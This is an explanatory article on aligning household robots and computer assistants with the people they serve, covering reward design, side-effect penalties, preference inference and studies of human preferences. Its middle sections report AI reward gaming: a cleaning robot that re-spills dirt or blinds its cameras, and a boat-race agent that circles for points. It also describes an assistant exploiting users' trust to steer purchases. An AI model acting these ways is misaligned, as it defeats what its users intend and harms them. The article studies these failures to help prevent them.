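# Aligning household robots and personal computer assistants with the people they serve

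## What does it mean for a household robot or computer assistant to be aligned with the people it serves?

A household robot does physical chores in a home. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a person's software, files and accounts for them. Both take short instructions in ordinary language and have to turn them into hundreds of small actions that nobody spelled out. Aligning these machines means getting them to act on what the people concerned want. The subject draws on robotics, machine learning and the study of human preferences, and researchers disagree about how much of it remains unsolved.

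Suppose a resident tells a professional cleaner who has never been in the house to "tidy the living room." The cleaner knows how to vacuum, fold a blanket and stack books. But she doesn't know that the heap of plastic bricks on the rug is a castle a child has spent days building, that one of the newspapers by the armchair contains a relative's obituary, or that the pill box is on the coffee table because the grandfather forgets his tablets when he can't see it. The residents also disagree about whether a tidy room is one with empty surfaces or one where they can find things, and the person who gave the instruction may have no right to decide where a lodger's unopened letter goes. Being better at cleaning wouldn't tell her any of this. Because the instruction is incomplete, she can ask questions and make guesses based on years of working in other people's houses, and a machine needs some substitute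 for both. A computer-use agent told to "clear out my inbox" lacks the same kinds of information.

### Three kinds of failure

The machine may be unable to do the job. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, recalled that some colleagues dismissed talk of long-run danger because robots could not yet tie knots or fold laundry. Such failures are easy to see and count.

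A machine can also do its job in a way nobody wanted. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, uses the robot vacuum as an example. Its designers know that the owner wants a clean floor, but the vacuum only runs a procedure that they expect to work most of the time, so when a kitten has soiled the carpet, it smears the mess across the room. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* reports another example from a lecture by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which a domestic robot with hungry children to feed and an empty fridge cooks the family cat. The robot may be an excellent cook, but it has no way to weigh the cat's sentimental value against its nutritional value.

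The remaining failure is to serve one person at another's expense. A robot may tidy the living room exactly as the resident who gave the order likes it, but put the grandfather's pill box in a drawer and the lodger's letter in the bin. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, distinguishes accidents, where a system botches a task for the people it works for, from externalities, where it causes problems for anyone else. Externalities can come from the system's own actions or from its interactions with another party, and Critch thinks the second kind is harder to avoid. An office example would be two scheduling assistants that agree on a meeting time at a third colleague's expense.

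Definitions of alignment differ in how much of this they cover. Critch gives the usual definition as getting an AI system to try to do what a person or institution wants, which researchers call intent alignment, or to succeed in doing it, which they call impact alignment. A robot that drops a vase while moving it to safety is aligned in intent but not in impact. Both versions assume that only one party's wishes count. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023 and found that definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing altogether. They define alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that, among other things, balances the conflicting demands created by different groups' values. Nobody could test a robot against this definition as it stands,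 but it fits a home better than the one-party definition, since most homes have several people and their habits change.

In a shared home, alignment has to cover everyone whose interests the machine's actions affect: the owner, other residents, guests, carers, and people who receive the machine's messages.

"Want" also has several meanings. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in an instruction, an answer or a setting, such as "keep the coffee table clear". A revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. The same person may put three magazines back on that table every evening. An underlying preference is what they would want if they were informed and had time to reflect. People disagree about whether such a preference always exists.

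### How training shapes what the machine does

These preferences can affect the machine's behaviour only through its policy, the rule that turns what the machine observes into what it does. The policy is usually a trained neural network. In recent robots it is often a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. A computer-use agent's policy takes in the contents of a screen or a file and outputs clicks, keystrokes and commands.

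Training a policy from demonstrations teaches it to copy them. A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task, or making the robot do it. People often record demonstrations by teleoperation, controlling the robot at a distance while a computer logs each camera image and movement command. Engineers cut the recordings into pairs of an observation *o* (the images and the instruction) and the action *a* that the person took at that moment. They then adjust the network's parameters θ to minimise the sum of −log π_θ(*a* | *o*) over all the pairs, where π_θ(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the policy assigns to action *a* given observation *o*. This makes the recorded actions more probable, but the sum includes no measure of what anybody wanted. If the demonstrators always put loose papers in the recycling, the trained policy will tend to do the same, even in a house where the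 papers matter.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a reward function, which is a formula that scores outcomes. The policy often practises in simulation, because early attempts are clumsy and the method needs a great many of them. The formula gives each step a score *r*, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions that led to higher totals more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. The weak point is the formula, which can reward behaviour its designers did not want. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, repeat a textbook warning that a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up could keep spilling dirt to collect it again. They also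 cite a real case in which a system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles for points instead of finishing the race.

In a comment on Critch's post, alignment researcher Rohin Shah calls the difficulty common to both methods the specification problem, which is finding a training signal that will lead a system to behave as one would like. He lists demonstrations, corrections and comparisons between options as possible signals. A machine can collect comparisons through preference queries, which are questions it asks a person to learn what they want, such as which of two shelf arrangements looks better.

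### Obedience, judgement and acting on what one has learned

ARCHES, by Critch and David Krueger, is about the risk of human extinction. The sixth of its twenty-nine research directions is preference learning, which it defines as ensuring that an AI system can learn to behave in accordance with the preferences of another system, such as a human. Most of what the paper says about preference learning applies just as well to household robots and computer assistants.

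Critch and Krueger give the analogy of an executive who asks an employee to help raise profits. She hopes he won't hack a competitor's bank account, or conspire to have her fired and replaced by somebody more effective, but she could never list everything he shouldn't do. He has to infer it from context. Critch and Krueger conclude that a machine must balance literal obedience with independent judgement, and they point out that it can err in either direction. A factory system told to make as many paperclips as possible should not convert everything within reach into paperclips, but if it makes none, its owners will replace it with a system that does.

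A household robot that takes instructions purely literally clears everything off the living room rug, including a toy castle. One with too much latitude puts a worn armchair out on the kerb to improve the room. One that treats every object as possibly precious leaves the room as it was, and its owner returns it to the shop. ARCHES calls for a procedure to balance these tendencies but does not supply one.

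The full problem, which Critch and Krueger call preference alignment, includes both learning what someone prefers and acting on it. It can be written as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's preferences, *p*. The machine keeps a probability P(*p*) for each candidate, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the action *a* with the highest value of Σ P(*p*) · V(*a*, *p*), where V(*a*, *p*) measures how good the action and its consequences are for someone with preferences *p*.

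A machine that guesses well what people want also needs to weigh the harm of being wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 0.9 probability that some toy bricks are loose and the family would like them in the box, and a 0.1 probability that they are a castle the child wants to keep. Boxing loose bricks is worth 1, boxing the castle is worth −20, and leaving the bricks alone is worth 0. Boxing them then has an expected value of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the machine should leave them, even though it thinks the family probably wants them boxed. If it always acted on the most likely interpretation, it would wreck a castle one time in ten in this situation, even if its probabilities were accurate.

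Learning what people want is also difficult. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Critch and Krueger describe the general task as solving B(*p*) = *b* for *p*, where *p* is a person's preferences, *b* is the behaviour an observer sees, and B is the mapping from one to the other. But B also depends on the person's beliefs, attention, memory and motor skill. If the observer's model leaves out mistaken beliefs, the observer will conclude that someone who fails at a task wanted to fail. Reading more into people's actions does not always help, either. ARCHES cites experiments by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan (2019) in which human and robot did better together when the robot took the human's actions literally than when it treated them as deliberate lessons, even when the human was trying to teach.

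A system could also learn a person's preferences very well, and somebody could use that knowledge against them. Critch and Krueger describe a strategy of satisfying people's short-term preferences to gain their trust, then exploiting that trust in ways those people later regret. A shopping assistant that learned what time of day its owner stops comparing prices, and took advantage of it, would succeed at preference learning but fail at preference alignment.

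### If firms profit from solving it, why is it still an open problem?

A company that sells household robots has a commercial reason to align them with the people they serve, and some researchers have found this encouraging. In slides for a January 2017 conference, Russell (2017) listed among his reasons for optimism that even "subintelligent systems in human environments" need value alignment and that the economic incentives are strong. The slides also included a mock headline about a deranged robot cooking the family's kitten, and a real incident of that kind would hurt sales.

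Critch's November 2020 post argues that preference learning will most likely be used to model consumers just well enough to make products they want to use and advertisements they want to click on. Because the advertising industry has always depended on preference learning, he expects it to be well funded, and he thinks additional research mostly brings products to market sooner. He scored the field's neglect, meaning how far technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary, at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 1 for 2020, and forecast 0 for 2030. He scored its helpfulness in preventing human extinction at 1 out of 10.

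Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and working "just well enough" to sell a product is a lower bar than serving the people in the house. He rated human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people and machines work together, much higher, at 6 out of 10 for helpfulness, with its neglect score falling only from 4 in 2020 to 3 in 2030. He rated it higher because it forces researchers to think about real people, their values and their vulnerabilities. Household robots belong to that field at least as much as to preference learning, so even by Critch's own scores, the market had not fully solved the problem of aligning them.

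In one of several objections in the comments under the post, Nisan expected technology companies to have an incentive to deploy AI with "slipshod alignment". He would accept Critch's claim if passing internal review and not immediately triggering lawsuits meant that a product was aligned enough, but he doubted that it did. He was worried about catastrophe, and preventing one is a far stricter test than tidying a room. But household products go through the same checks, which catch only the problems that reviewers test for and people sue over.

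Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned Critch's account of how firms decide to release a product. They were discussing robustness, the reliability of a system when conditions differ from those in training, but Critch had made the same complaint about preference learning, that progress mainly speeds up release. In his model, a firm releases a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so better methods bring the release forward without making the product more reliable at launch. Christiano thought it more plausible that a firm releases a product once the sum of several qualities, such as reliability and speed, reaches a threshold. Better methods would then give buyers a more reliable product. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that one can treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data, and both models include only the reliability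 that a firm can measure or that its customers will punish it for lacking.

Shah gave the incentives more credit than the others did. He put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10% if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing special about it, and cited strong existing incentives as the main reason for that figure. He disagreed with Critch about the ranking because he was less sure that the market would deal with preference learning and more hopeful about governance. Another commenter, William_S, could accept that ordinary preference learning would progress by default, but asked whether Critch's scepticism extended to preferences on reflection, which are close to what "underlying preference" means here. This is a good question because what people buy and click is evidence of revealed preferences, but Critch did not reply to it in the thread.

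### What a paying customer would notice

The argument from incentives relies on complaints, returns and bad reviews, so it holds only to the extent that buyers know what the machine did. They know much more about some failures than others.

| What happens | Does the buyer find out? |
|---|---|
| The robot leaves half the toys on the floor | At once |
| It breaks a vase or spreads a pet's mess | At once, or on coming home |
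| It recycles the newspaper with the obituary | Perhaps months later, with no way to tell who threw it out |
| An assistant steers its owner towards purchases the owner would reject on reflection | Probably not, since each purchase looks like the owner's own choice |
| The robot puts the grandfather's pill box in a drawer | Only if he mentions it or misses his tablets |
| It records a guest on camera, or an assistant sends a curt message in the owner's name | The guest or the recipient may know; the buyer often will not |

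Critch's forecast looks reasonable for the failures near the top, which commercial pressure should handle well. That pressure weakens when the loss is delayed or hard to trace. It may even encourage steered purchases, because the seller gains from a preference that the owner would disown. A more basic problem is that guests and message recipients did not buy the machine and cannot return it. Even a buyer who knows about the problem may not mind, and residents may want incompatible things.

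Russell sees the same pattern in whole industries. In the NZ Herald's *How can we ensure that computers do what we want*, he describes corporations as systems with a bad objective, built to maximise shareholder returns while ignoring other preferences, such as preserving the environment. The article draws a parallel with the carbon tax, which makes a firm pay for harm to outsiders. Critch, answering Christiano, argued that making systems more aligned with their users would not fix this, and that the systems should instead fit into the society around them by being transparent, legibly beneficial and legibly fair.

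If buyers will not demand that, someone else has to, and the commenters disagreed about how well regulation would work. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, noted that regulators already require such companies to document every step of development and can keep a product off the market. He saw no technical obstacle to regulating other AI systems that deal with the public the same way. Daniel Filan was warier because established firms often capture their regulators, and the resulting rules are lenient toward them while keeping competitors out.

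## Why is an instruction not enough?

The dirt-spilling robot of the previous section goes back to a footnote in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995). Suppose the robot earns one point per gram it collects and the floor has 50 grams on it. If it vacuums once and stops, it scores 50. If it keeps emptying its bin onto the rug and vacuuming again, its score rises to 100, then 150, but the floor is never cleaner than after the first pass. The owner cares about how clean the floor is, but the weight of the collected dirt is easier to measure. Rewarding cleanliness also has loopholes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that a robot rewarded for an absence of mess might switch off its own cameras, or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

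In those cases the formula rewards the wrong thing, but a formula can also reward something the owner wants and leave out everything else. Suppose an engineer gives a tidying robot 10 points for each toy it puts in the box and subtracts 1 point for each second it takes. Six toys are on the living room floor, and the robot can take one of three routes.

| Route | Time | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
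| Straight past the side table | 20 seconds | Breaks a vase | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Round the table and over a newspaper | 24 seconds | Tears the page with the obituary | 60 − 24 = 36 |
| Round both | 31 seconds | None | 60 − 31 = 29 |

The robot takes the first route. It may be able to predict that the vase will break, but the formula has no term for vases, so the route that saves eleven seconds scores higher. If the engineer adds a penalty of 100 points for a broken vase, the first route's score drops to −60 and the robot tears the newspaper instead. Amodei and colleagues ask what a designer should do if there are "many different kinds of 'vase'", such as an electrical socket the robot could short-circuit or a wall it could damage. They doubt that anyone could find and penalise them all.

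Instructions in ordinary language also leave out part of what the user wants. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space. The user doesn't mean current projects or files with no backup, even though deleting the largest old files would free the most space.

People often leave out part of what they want when they give an instruction. One reason, according to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), is that people who teach a robot have limited working memory, so they attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others. Another is that a room is already mostly the way people want it, so they don't think to ask for it to stay that way. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves, the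 sooner the better. The robot might do things no diner would think to forbid in advance, such as tracking oil across the furniture, knocking over the wine cabinet, trying to keep serving during a power cut, or splitting each dish into several smaller ones.

### Penalising change in general

An engineer who can't list every object a robot shouldn't break, such as a vase, could penalise the robot for any change it makes to the room. Amodei and colleagues think this should often help, because a room already reflects what people want, and a random change is more likely to make it worse than better.

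The crudest version subtracts *p* points for every object that ends up different. In the example, the harmless route changes six objects, all of them toys, and each of the other two routes changes seven. The harmless route then scores 29 − 6*p*, the vase-breaking route scores 40 − 7*p*, and the third scores 36 − 7*p*. Leaving the toys on the floor scores 0. No value of *p* makes the robot tidy up and spare the vase, because the harmless route beats the vase-breaking one only if *p* is above 11, and it then scores less than −37, which is worse than doing nothing.

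Comparing the room with its starting state would also lead the robot to undo changes that other people make. Researchers therefore usually compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But Amodei and colleagues note that doing nothing can be unsafe too, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

Later penalties count lost options instead of changed objects. Relative reachability penalises a robot for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had stood still. Someone can take the toys out of the box again, but nobody can unbreak the vase, so in the example a penalty of more than 11 points for irreversible changes gets the right result. A related method, attainable utility preservation, scores each action *a* as

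R(*a*) − λ · |Q(*a*) − Q(nothing)|

where R is the reward for the task, Q measures how well the robot could still pursue some other goal afterwards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects in their simulations. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts as the agent runs, which allows a formal guarantee on how often it breaks its limits.

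These penalties can backfire. One of the agents in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) earned a bonus for keeping its starting state reachable. It went around a vase in one test, but in another it had to move a box. Every way of moving the box lost the bonus, so the agent took the fastest path and pushed the box into a corner. The only method that passed all the tests rewarded the agent for keeping future tasks possible and compared its actions with a baseline policy.

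Whether a robot can undo an action is also a poor guide to whether residents will mind it. Moving the grandfather's pill box to a drawer may do serious harm even though it is easy to reverse, and everyone wants rotten food thrown out even though that can't be undone. Shah and Krasheninnikov add that a robot sent for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee machine. A penalty on impact discourages changes whether or not people want them, so a robot still needs some idea of which changes matter to people.

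### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes into account the situations the engineer had in mind when she wrote the reward function. If none of her test rooms contained a vase, a reward function that ignores vases and one that forbids breaking them would have produced the same behaviour in every test, so writing the first is no evidence that she doesn't care about vases.

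In their method, *v* is the reward function she wrote and *w* is a candidate for the one she intended. Both are lists of weights, one for each feature of the outcome, such as toys boxed or vases broken. The probability of each candidate is

P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β *w*·φ_*v*) / Z(*w*)

Here φ_*v* lists the average feature totals that a robot following *v* would produce in the training environment, so *w*·φ_*v* is the average reward that *w* assigns to that behaviour. β measures how skilled the engineer is at writing reward functions, and at β = 0 her choice carries no information. Z(*w*) sums the same exponential over every reward function she could have written, so that a candidate doesn't look likely merely because it scores all behaviour highly. P(*w*) is the robot's belief before it sees her reward function.

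If the training rooms have no vases, the vase entry in φ_*v* is zero whatever she writes, so the vase weight doesn't affect the result. The robot becomes fairly sure about toys and time but stays as uncertain about vases as it started.

The robot still has to plan cautiously. Suppose it gives equal probability to weights of −100, 0 and +100 for a broken vase, and the same for a torn newspaper. The average of each is zero, so a robot that maximises its expected score still breaks the vase. (Maximising the expected score protected the toy castle in the previous section only because that example assumed a large loss for wrecking it.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst-case score. The worst-case scores are −60 for the first route, −64 for the second and 29 for the third, so the robot takes the third route and goes round both objects, though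 nobody mentioned either.

The researchers tested the idea in Lavaland, a grid on which a simulated robot travels to a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, which the engineer had forgotten about, and the researchers counted how many runs touched it. In one version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed during training, but one mistook lava for the target. A robot using the method reliably avoided the lava in both of these simple versions, and touched it much less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally.

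Two harder versions had no lava indicator. Instead, each square gave the robot 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. When the engineer's reward came from a formula fitted directly to those numbers, the results were about as good as before. When a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse, because the classifier had to give lava one of those labels and there was a good chance it would label at least one lava square a target. A household robot could have the same problem. If its vision system labels a castle as loose toys, later reasoning about what the owner meant can't recover the fact that it was a castle.

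The method assumes that the engineer chose a good reward for the rooms she tested, that the robot knows which rooms those were, and that her mistakes follow a simple random pattern. It also assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of features, or close to one. A manufacturer could keep a record of its training rooms, but there is no record of what a resident was picturing when she said "tidy up". Worst-case planning also has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot which avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. A new house is full of unfamiliar things, so a robot that avoided them all would get little tidying done. They expected that the designer would need to answer follow-up questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by letting her write a separate reward function for each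 of several environments, then treating them all as evidence about one intended function.

### Evidence from the state of the house

A robot using inverse reward design is careful around a vase because it knows nothing about vases. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) noticed that if people have been walking past a vase and it is still intact, that is evidence that they want it to stay intact.

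Suppose a resident who doesn't care about a vase in the hallway would break it on 2% of days, and one who does care would break it on 0.1% of days. The vase survives 100 days with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 in the first case and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 in the second. A robot that began with even odds and finds the vase intact after 100 days should be about 87% sure that the resident cares. After only ten days, it should be about 55% sure. If the vase is on a high shelf where nobody would knock it over, its survival isn't evidence either way.

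The full method imagines every history *h* that could have led to the state *s*₀ in which the robot finds the house:

P(*s*₀ | *w*) = Σ P(*h* | *w*)

It then picks the reward weights *w* that make *s*₀ most probable. The calculation assumes that the resident, Alice, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward she can expect after taking it. So she nearly always takes an option that is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random between options that are about equally good. The robot then acts on *w*_Alice + λ*w*_stated, where *w*_Alice is the weights it inferred, *w*_stated is the weights it was given, and λ sets the balance between them.

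Shah and colleagues compared this with three alternatives in small grid worlds. The change penalty in the table below penalises any difference from the starting state's features.

| Task | Stated reward only | Change penalty | Relative reachability | Inference from *s*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Do the same near a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
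| Pick apples, with no stated reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Keep a toy train powered, with a reward for doing so | Passes | Passes only if weak | Passes only if weak | Passes |
| Keep it powered, with no reward for doing so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The change penalty failed with the moving train because the robot immediately broke the train to stop its position from changing. In the apple test, the robot saw two apples in a basket, inferred that somebody had put them there, and went to pick more.

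The last row is the high-shelf problem. Alice would never have gone near the vase, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact and walked over it. The method did pass this test when the robot didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered some histories in which she passed the vase. The robot could also behave correctly for partly mistaken reasons. When it found the train running and one battery missing, it concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and also disliked batteries, because the evidence barely distinguished between the two.

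The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long a time, it still infers well what to avoid but is worse at inferring what to do, because someone who has collected only two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to want apples much.

These were proofs of concept in which the robot knew exactly how its world worked and the researchers had chosen the relevant features by hand. A successor, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), replaces much of this built-in knowledge with neural networks that simulate backwards in time from what the robot sees. The method recovered fairly good behaviour for simulated bodies, including a running cheetah, in some cases from a single snapshot. A lived-in house is harder to learn from, partly because several people have shaped it.

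The method works best on things that take effort. Someone had to build a brick castle, so a robot using the method would have reason to leave it alone. Leaving a newspaper by an armchair takes no effort, so the robot can't tell whether someone is keeping it for an obituary or hasn't got round to recycling it. Similarly, the pill box on the coffee table could be there on purpose or because someone forgot it. Mess causes a more basic difficulty. If Alice's room is untidy, the method infers that she doesn't care much about tidiness, even though she has asked the robot to tidy. Adding the two sets of weights only hides this conflict in the choice of λ. Ideally, Shah and Krasheninnikov would have the robot notice the conflict and ask her.

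### Can language models supply what is missing?

Both methods date from before language models could give sensible answers to questions about housework. Anyone can now ask such a model whether a robot should break a vase to save eleven seconds and get the answer no, without an engineer writing a penalty for vases. Its answers also reflect that people usually want to keep their unopened letters, that medicines should stay out of a toddler's reach, and that a half-built castle probably belongs to a child. This is a real advance on a hand-written formula, and it covers much of what instructions leave out.

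Models can know these things and still not act on them. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) removed a request to behave morally from the briefing for a simulated tractor driver, and six reasoning models then each drove over more than 84% of the animals in their way. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested models on scenarios they had selected for difficulty, and the best model met all the unstated requirements in only 48.3% of them. Better models may close the gap between knowing and acting, because current models already have the knowledge.

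A robot can't work out some facts about a particular home from common sense. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen instructions, separates gaps that common sense or safety knowledge can fill from gaps about personal preference. Under its guidelines, a good model usually shouldn't ask about common sense but should always ask about preferences, which *AmbiK* calls "unique and fickle". For example, a robot should know to wash the vegetables without being told, but it can't work out which of two mixing bowls the cook likes.

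*LUDIUS* (2026), a test of social intelligence for household robots, includes tasks in which the request alone never reveals the right action. The robot has to remember a person's routines, preferences, constraints such as an allergy or a religious diet, or which of two similar objects belongs to whom. A pattern counts as a routine only after the robot has seen it at least twice. Some missing facts are easier to get because the robot can look for them. The robot in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) explores an unfamiliar place to fill the gaps in an instruction. The method assumes that the robot can see what it needs from the right spot, after moving something out of the way if necessary. It could find out this way which cupboard holds the plates, but not whether someone wants to keep a newspaper, unless they had written that on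 it.

Suppose two flats have the same furniture and the same old newspaper on the same chair, and both residents say "tidy the living room." One is keeping the paper for an obituary and the other wants it gone. A robot that relies only on the instruction, what its cameras see and its general knowledge has the same information in both flats, so it has no basis for treating them differently. If it knows that, say, one household in twenty keeps such papers for a reason, it can sensibly put the paper to one side. This takes little effort and protects the obituary, but the other resident still has a newspaper she wanted gone. Training on more homes could make the one-in-twenty estimate more accurate, but the robot still wouldn't know whether the resident it was serving wanted to keep the paper.

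## Do people know what they want from a robot?

A robot that can't tell whether an old newspaper matters could ask the resident or watch what she does with other papers. Both approaches assume that her wishes are settled. That is true if she is saving an obituary, but people also say one thing, do another, and would want a third thing if they thought about it.

A resident may say she wants a clear coffee table but leave three magazines on it every evening. Her stated and revealed preferences conflict, and she may want neither. If a friend asked her about it, she might realize that she likes to read there after dinner but hates coming down to clutter in the morning, so she would want the magazines out in the evening and gone by breakfast. A robot that followed her words would take them away while she was still reading, and one that copied her habits would never move them.

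Her habits may also have little to do with what she likes; there may be no other surface within reach of the sofa. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that people can act against their own values because of their surroundings or a trade-off with something else they value. Instructions are an imperfect guide too, because people may not foresee their effects. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, studied a system in which users mark limits on a robot's movements using a screen, and warn that users may misjudge what those limits do. A parent who bars the robot from the hallway during the baby's nap may not realise that this also keeps it out of the kitchen.

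### Drivers who prefer not to be driven their own way

Self-driving cars make this gap convenient to measure, because researchers can record how someone drives and then play the drive back with that person as a passenger. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, did this with 15 students, twelve of them aged 18 to 24. Each student first drove for 15 to 20 minutes in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. The 9.6-mile track had 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car.

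At a later session, the students rode through six of these tasks, which the researchers had combined into four tests. They experienced each test in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. None of them knew that their own driving was included. People in a pilot study had recognised their own driving from the quirks of the simulator's controls, so the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out some of the wobble. The students rated every ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers separately scored how defensive each style was, using measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through a turn.

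Nine of the 15 students preferred a driving style other than their own in at least one test, and on average the preferred styles were more defensive than the students' own (p = 0.012). Yet in each test, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. But between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving. One student, watching a replay of their own lane change, said the car had left more room than they would have. In defensiveness, the style students preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with how they really drove.

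Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. The ratings could also mean that students who enjoyed a ride assumed it was their own driving. Either way, a car that copied its owner would often give a ride the owner wouldn't choose, and asking "does this feel like your driving?" wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The study had only 15 participants, and its main result is less certain than the p-value implies, because the calculation treats their roughly 60 comparisons as independent. The shift towards defensive driving was significant in only two of the four tests, and in another the students on average preferred something more aggressive than their own driving. They also had to choose from four styles, which may not have included the one they would have liked most. The headline of BGR's *Riders Want Autonomous Cars That Drive Like Humans, Not Machines*,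 about research at the University of Warwick, does not necessarily contradict the shift towards defensive driving. Passengers can want a car to drive like a human without wanting it to drive like them, and the defensive style in the simulator was itself a recording of a person driving.

At the University of Massachusetts Lowell, Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera studied how people want a robot arm to move, first with 10 participants and then with 20. Participants demonstrated a task, such as putting dishes into a dishwasher, and the robot repeated it, adjusting its motion over several rounds to suit them. They then demonstrated another task, such as closing the dishwasher, and the robot tried to reuse the preferences it had learned. The motions it could choose from came from a Pareto front, the set of motions that can't get better on one measure, such as smoothness, without getting worse on another.

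*Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, a press release from the publisher ELSP, reports that preferences differed between people and between tasks. For example, how smoothly people wanted the arm to move when loading a dish poorly predicted how they wanted it to close the door. Participants also wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than in their own demonstrations. Some of that gap may exist only because smooth motions are hard to demonstrate. Even so, as with the cars, a robot that faithfully copied the demonstration would move in a way its owner disliked.

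Preferences varied from person to person, but Hertel and colleagues found some common trends, including a preference for smooth motion. A manufacturer could therefore make smooth motion the default and leave the rest to each household. The experiments covered short tasks with a single arm, so they provide little evidence about how people want a robot to clear a whole room.

People may also change their minds as they get used to a machine. *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (2026), a study of a powered leg brace, leaves to future work how users' preferred trade-offs change with longer use. For household robots, the most useful evidence would come from asking residents what they want before the robot arrives and again after several weeks. Some engineers already plan for such change. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptable Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*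 (2024) combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning on several objectives, so that the way a robot moves around people can adapt after training.

### Preferences that people make up when asked

Psychologists also explain these mismatches by suggesting that people may have no stored preference to report. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

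Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should ask at least as much for it as for the riskier one. But 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. A likely reason is that when people set a price, they start from the size of the prize and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas when they choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning.

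In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, so their answer depends partly on how they are asked. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose a model of how this happens, in which a person evaluates the options in several separate ways, weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. The woman with the magazines might evaluate the table for comfort and for tidiness. If her mother is about to visit, tidiness will matter more to her decision than it did the night before, though neither evaluation has changed.

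A robot can misjudge what people want if it treats every answer as a report of a fixed preference. Suppose it can tidy quickly or thoroughly. When it asks a resident to choose between the two, she thinks about the noise and picks quick tidying 80% of the time. When it asks her to score each on a separate day, she looks at the finished room and scores thorough tidying higher 80% of the time.

Many preference-learning systems use the same exponential model of choice as the method that learned from the state of a house. If *U* is an option's value to her and β is her consistency, an 80% preference means that

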